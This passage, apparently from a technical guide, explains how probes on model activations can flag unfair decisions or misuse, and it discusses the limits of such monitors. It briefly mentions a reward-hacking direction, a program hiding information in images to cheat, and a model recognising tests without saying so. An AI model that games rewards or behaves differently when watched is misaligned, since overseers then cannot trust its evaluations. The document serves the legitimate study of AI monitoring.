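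A value probe should be compared with other methods. For example, a company that wants to find unfair decisions can ask the model whether a decision is unfair, train an ordinary text classifier on the probe's examples, and compare both methods with the probe at the same false alarm rate.

Asking the model can work well in practice. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic appends a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude responds with a brief safety assessment. This takes little extra compute because the server still holds the intermediate results for the conversation. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model,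 so they leave out any harm that both models miss.

### Rules that a person can read

A linear probe has thousands of weights, and reading them does not reveal what the probe responds to. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, November 2026) describes a possible remedy. The method starts with sparse autoencoder features, many of which have short descriptions such as "offers" or "personal names". A program turns each feature into yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is active anywhere in the text or at the last token. It then looks for a short rule that connects a few of these conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

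A spam rule might flag any text that contains an offer and doesn't end with a personal name. It would flag "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John". Anyone who reads the rule can see that a spammer could get past it by signing off with a name.

On 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, the rules used 3.8 features on average and classified 80.5 percent of texts correctly. A probe on all 16,384 features of one layer reached 81.7 percent, and the best ordinary activation probe for each task averaged 83.8 percent. The rules had an advantage because they could use every layer and token, while the other probes read only the last token at one layer. With the same restriction, the rules fell to 74.0 percent.

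Readable rules may suit values less well than topics. On 13 tasks that depend on which concepts a text contains, such as spam or sentiment, they beat the probe trained on all features by 2.6 percentage points. On 11 tasks that depend on relations between statements or ideas, they trailed it by 5.6 points, and by 8.5 points on a task about moral duties. For example, whether a bonus is fair depends on who did the work and who gets the money, and a rule that only checks whether the text mentions work and money would miss this.

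Spanioli and David also showed that a server running 1,000 rules at once kept 97 to 98 percent of its normal speed. But a language model generates the feature descriptions, and some are vague or wrong, so a rule can be easy to read and still misleading. The accuracy figures come from fixed test sets, not live traffic. Nobody has yet tested whether people understand these rules better than the largest weights of a linear probe.

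A simpler check, which works with any probe, is to read the texts with the highest scores. Goodfire did this for a reward-hacking direction computed from synthetic code examples. The top results from internet text included a passage about computers built to do well only in speed tests, and one about a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. Neither resembles the training examples, so the direction evidently responds to more than code. Because this check covers only the top of the scale, a reviewer should also read texts just above and just below the threshold, where a small difference in score would change the decision.

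### Certifying a model's values

Certifying that a model values fairness would require showing that it favours fairness and acts on it, and a probe reading alone establishes neither. A lack of warnings from the probe is also weak evidence of fairness. Suppose a probe catches 90 percent of unfair decisions and flags none of 1,000 test conversations. At 95 percent confidence, up to 0.33 percent of the model's decisions could still be unfair, which would be 3,300 unfair decisions in a million conversations. Even this calculation assumes that the test resembles real use and that the probe's catch rate still holds.

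Probe readings could add to evidence from tests and real use, but they could not replace it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where they gave inaccurate rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. It considers the three together stronger evidence than any one alone because each has different gaps.

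Anthropic is similarly cautious about more elaborate tools that read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates an activation into text. One copy of the model describes the activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward a faithful explanation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's output suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

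Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants to monitor activations because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 its interpretability team considered these tools too unreliable to serve as the main safeguard. The team was not judging linear probes specifically. Still, Anthropic has full access to its models and can test its monitors, so an outside user with a single value probe has even less reason to rely on it alone.

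### What to record for each reading

A reading should come with enough information for someone else to repeat it, rebuild the probe and judge whether the result still applies. Any change to the model, the serving configuration or the kind of text requires new tests. Anyone who trains a model against a probe's readings must validate those readings again before relying on them.

| Item | What to write down |
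|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, including any fine-tuning or quantization |
| Serving configuration | Hardware, number of GPUs, software versions, number format, batch size |
| Layer and position | The layer and the tokens that the probe reads, and any prompt around the text |
| Training data | Positive and negative examples, who wrote and labelled them, the fitting method and the penalty |
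| Seed | Every random seed, and how many others the team tried |
| Threshold | Its value, the data used to set it and the cost assigned to each kind of error |
| Flip rate | The share of verdicts that change between serving configurations |
| Spread over rebuilt probes | The standard deviation of scores and the share of changed verdicts, with new examples |
| Controls | Results for text-only classifiers, the model's own answer and texts that differ only in the value |
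| Date of last validation | When the team last tested the probe on labelled texts from actual use, and how common true cases were |
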